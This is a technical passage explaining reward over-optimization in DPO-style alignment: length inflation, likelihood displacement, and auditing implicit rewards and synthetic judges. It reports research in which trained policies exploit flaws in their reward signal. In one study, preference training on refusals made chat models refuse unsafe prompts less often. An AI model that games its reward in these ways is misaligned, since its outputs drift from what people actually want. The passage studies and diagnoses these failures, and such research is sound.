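In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. The SLiC loss is zero for any pair whose implicit reward gap is at least 1. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of β, so some policies stayed near the reference model and others moved far from it. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

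Win rates rose with KL divergence at first and then fell, as they do in RLHF. With a small β, most policies peaked after a quarter of the dataset, so repeated passes over the same comparisons can't have caused the decline. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and over-optimized almost at once. IPO policies moved less than those trained with the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters they showed little or no over-optimization. This fits Azar and colleagues' argument that the DPO loss enforces the KL penalty too weakly.

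The researchers also fitted a formula from the earlier work on RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ stands for quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. The formula fits the win rates with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in $d$ fits about as well. The results therefore support a similar rise and fall in both methods more than they support this particular formula.

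In RLHF, over-optimization shows up as a reward score that rises while quality falls. A DPO run has no such score, and its own statistics are poor substitutes. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward correlated much with the win rate. For IPO they correlated weakly, but only because larger models did better on every measure. A developer who watched only these numbers would not know when to stop training.

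Later work has reduced the problem without bringing back a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the comparisons to account for how far the policy has moved from the reference model. At β = 0.01, this method and an earlier one called χPO avoided over-optimization, but most earlier methods did not, even those with their own regularizers. At β = 0.1, the new method moved further from the reference model than its competitors and performed better. Theorists are still working on guarantees, as in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* treats over-optimization as a danger for both approaches, since reward models and direct losses can both push a policy into regions where the feedback is a poor guide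 to quality.

### Longer answers

Longer answers are the easiest symptom of over-optimization to see. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. The preferred responses were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries, but the trained models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data.

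To find out why, the researchers looked at the implicit reward. It had little or no relation to length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own responses. They concluded that DPO fails in the same way as RLHF, because its reward extrapolates badly to responses unlike those it was fitted to.

Some of that correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. The reward is β times the sum of the log-ratios for each token, and on text that the policy itself writes, the expected log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If it averages 0.1 per token and β is 0.1, a 100-token answer scores 1 and a 200-token answer scores 2, even when the comparisons never favored length. Responses from the dataset don't have this built-in trend. The doubled length is therefore better evidence of a fault than the correlation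 is.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α points per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the derivation of DPO. The expression inside σ becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)$$

With α = 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1, so the pair's initial weight in the gradient is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Training gives more weight to pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, where greater length can't explain the choice.

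The penalty worked well on dialogue. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. The penalized policy kept improving for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The researchers suspect that ordinary DPO peaked early because GPT-4, the judge, rates long answers more highly.

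Length is only part of the problem, though. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty, the hump remained and may have worsened. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the data. Its modified loss made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance.

### Responses that nobody judged

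Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimization in DPO to the weakness described earlier, that the loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses nobody judged. In their example, one person prefers the first of three responses to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. If the reference model gives all three equally often, a policy that gives the first two half the time each has the same loss as one that nearly always gives the third and splits the remaining probability equally between the first two.

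This shows what the loss permits, but not which policy training will produce. In the example, the two judgments push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, so a policy that starts at the reference model would stay there.

The researchers therefore ran a small experiment in which a recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step. They first fine-tuned it on a preferred sequence of actions, then trained it on a single comparison between that sequence and another. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, substantial probability shifted to sequences outside the comparison, and the compared sequences became less likely. Training can therefore go wrong this way even when the data contain no contradictions, but the experiment doesn't explain why one unjudged response gains probability rather than another.

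### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss improves "likelihood displacement". Displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In their simplest tests, a model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was benign because variants such as a lowercase "yes" replaced it.

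The cause lies in how a language model scores each token $z$, by multiplying its hidden representation $h$ by the token's weights $W_z$. Suppose that training changes only $h$. Each DPO update then moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$, and after moving a distance $t$ along it, the score of any token has changed by

$$t\,\big\langle W_z,\;W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}\big\rangle$$

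In a simple example, each vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0), and "Never", a stronger denial, is (−2, 1). The direction of training is then (1, −1), which points toward less emphasis but also more agreement. For each unit of $t$, the score of "Yes" rises by 1, while the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 3, respectively.

| | Yes | No | Never | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
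|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.693 |
| $t=1$ | 47.6% | 51.5% | 0.9% | 0.598 |
| $t=2$ | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.03% | 0.513 |

Training lowers the loss by making "No" about 437 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times at the start, but the model now usually says "Yes".

An explicit reward model could make the same mistake. If its representations of the three answers had these coordinates, training it until "No" scored 2 points above "Never" would also put "Yes" 2 points above "No", and reinforcement learning would favor "Yes". But a developer could discover the error by scoring "Yes" with the reward model before training any policy.

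For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden representations at every position in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers computed it for every comparison in UltraFeedback and trained models on sets of 512 comparisons from different parts of the range. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and became more likely in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other barely predicted these changes.

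In the most worrying result, using DPO to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. The researchers generated two responses to each prompt from each model and trained the model to prefer refusals. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and the training was much like teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never".

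Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses also raised the rate, but by less. The experiment is a severe test because the models trained only on refusals. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has worked well there.

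Rafailov and colleagues found the same in summarization. Win rates improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only later. Some drop in likelihood is expected anyway when the reference model was fine-tuned on those responses. A developer who sees a drop therefore can't tell whether it is harmful without reading the policy's current outputs.

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but researchers were still working on the fault in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how the probabilities of both responses tend to go to zero, and looks for replacements for the KL divergence that would prevent this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes the general decline from "squeezing", in which probability concentrates on outputs that already had high probability, and from the disproportionate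 suppression of responses that were already unlikely. In September, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still called displacement a "critical issue" for direct methods. It suggests that an ambiguous pair may hold useful information even when unsuitable for a loss that only widens margins.

### What a developer can inspect

Researchers can inspect a separate reward model before any policy trains on it. Christian (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models by having them score every possible one-token answer to prompts about values. Models with similar training objectives differed substantially. The models overvalued common tokens, and their scores depended on how a prompt was framed in ways that resemble human cognitive biases. Some were biased toward certain identity groups, and a policy trained on their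 scores could pick up those biases.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same method to trace such biases to the language models that developers turn into reward models. The biases persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. The researchers also computed implicit reward scores from the differences between two base models' log-probabilities, and these scores showed the same biases.

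So researchers can audit an implicit reward this way too, and one part of the audit takes less compute than it would with an explicit reward model. A single pass through the policy and the reference model gives the log-ratio of every possible first token, while an explicit reward model has to process each answer separately.

DPO's implicit reward exists only once the policy does, so the audit can stop a developer from releasing a bad policy but not from training one. The developer also can't look for Leike and colleagues' gap between the reward model and the reward that the policy seems to pursue, because a DPO policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward. Park and colleagues' models wrote answers that were far too long, and the implicit reward scored them highly. The researchers had to compare the answers with the dataset and use GPT-4 as an outside judge to detect the fault.

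A separate reward model also makes faults easier to correct. If it favors long answers, the developer can subtract a length penalty from its scores, check the new ranking on stored responses and then rerun only the reinforcement learning. The developer could also leave the policy unchanged, generate several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest corrected score. In Park and colleagues' method, the penalty is part of the loss, so every new value of α needs another training run. A DPO run takes fairly little compute, so this is less of a burden than it would be in RLHF.

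### What the saved policy and reference model still allow

A developer who keeps both models can recover much of this flexibility by using them together to score any new response. However, the scores aren't comparable across prompts and are less reliable on unfamiliar wording.

The pair can also show what a different β would have produced. The optimal policy for the implicit reward under a new penalty weight β′ is

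$$\pi'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

In the three-response example from the derivation of DPO, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the optimal policy at β = 1 has probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. For β′ = 2, the formula gives 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353, exactly the same as recomputing the policy from the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

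The same approach works for a changed reward. To penalize length after training, the developer can multiply each response's probability by $e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$ and rescale. For real language models the normalizer is intractable, but the developer can approximate the result by sampling responses from the policy and choosing among them with these weights. A response that the policy almost never produces will be missing from the sample, so this method can moderate a policy's habits more easily than restore an answer that training has suppressed.

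All of this requires the exact reference model. Scoring also takes a pass through two models as large as the policy, whereas an explicit reward model can be as small as the task allows. If new comparisons arrive, an RLHF developer can update the reward model and test it while the old policy remains in use. With DPO, the developer can update the reward only by training a new policy, though they don't have to release it.

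### Who supplies the preferences

Human labelers have also become less central to DPO. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods are now synthetic. A strong language model rates other models' responses, and these ratings determine which response is labeled as chosen. UltraFeedback was the first prominent dataset of this kind, and the developers of Tülu 3 expanded its method. These projects still use a separate scorer, which DPO seemed to eliminate, but they use it before training begins.

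The judge rates a fixed set of responses and never rates what the trained policy writes, so training can't search for answers that the judge overrates, as RLHF can with a reward model. But the judge also can't correct the policy when it moves toward responses outside the dataset, and any bias in the judge's ratings becomes part of the data. Lambert notes that GPT-4 is known to favor long answers and answers that resemble its own, so the chosen responses are somewhat more likely to come from OpenAI's models or from strong models with a similar style. If a small bias toward length in human choices was enough to double the length of the model's answers in Park and colleagues' work, a judge with a stronger bias could make the problem worse.

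A recent example is AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in October 2026. It uses a research question and excerpts from papers to write a report with citations. Wiggers (2026) explains in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* that scientists need reports that they can verify and that don't quietly broaden a study's conclusions.

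Ai2 trained *AstaBrief-8B* with supervised fine-tuning followed by offline DPO, according to its model card. Ai2 collected real users' questions and had models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 write two reports for each question. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 then compared the reports, and Ai2 kept only the pairs on which both judges agreed. Ai2 reports that the judges agreed with human preferences 95% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the pairs in Ai2's check were probably easier to tell apart.

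This check tests the judges much as held-out comparisons test a reward model, and the developers could do it before training a policy. Requiring the judges to agree should also remove some of each judge's quirks. It doesn't remove preferences that the two share, and both judges had written some of the reports in the collection.

AstaBrief's results suggest why the choice of judge matters. The Korean-language summary *AstaBrief, Ai2가 공개한, 과학 문헌 인용 보고서를 Claude 기반 모드보다 3.5배 빠르게* (2026) reports that AstaBrief was trained on 39,500 fine-tuning examples and only 6,600 DPO comparisons. On Ai2's own benchmark, it scored about as well as Ai2's slower, Claude-based system. On DeepScholarBench, an outside benchmark, its citation precision was 45, compared with 61 for the Claude-based system and 63 for another model, DR Tulu. The lower precision may come from AstaBrief's size or its single-step design.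 But judges who choose between whole reports may also give too little weight to whether each citation supports its sentence, and DPO has no later stage where a separate citation check could correct for that.

Some recipes don't need a person or model to compare answers. In the Olmo 3 recipe described earlier, the large Qwen model's answer is always the chosen one and the small model's is always the rejected one.

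There is still a reward behind such data, and one can calculate it. Let $S(y)$ and $W(y)$ be the probabilities that the strong and weak models give to a response, and suppose that each model answers independently. When a pair consists of responses $a$ and $b$, the chance that $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{S(a)\,W(b)}{S(a)\,W(b)+S(b)\,W(a)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{S(a)}{W(a)}-\log\frac{S(b)}{W(b)}\right)$$

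This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log(S/W)$ as the reward. For example, suppose the strong model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the weak model does so 50% of the time, and only one wrong answer is possible. When the two answers in a pair differ, the correct one is chosen 80% of the time, so the reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39. With unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution, DPO would learn this gap.

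The reward is thus itself a log-ratio of two language models, with the weak model as the reference. It is positive for whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one, whether that is reasoning correctly or using bullet points. A response that both models give equally often has a reward of zero, whether it is right or wrong. A developer can audit this reward before training a policy by using the two Qwen models to compute it for any response, without fitting a reward model.
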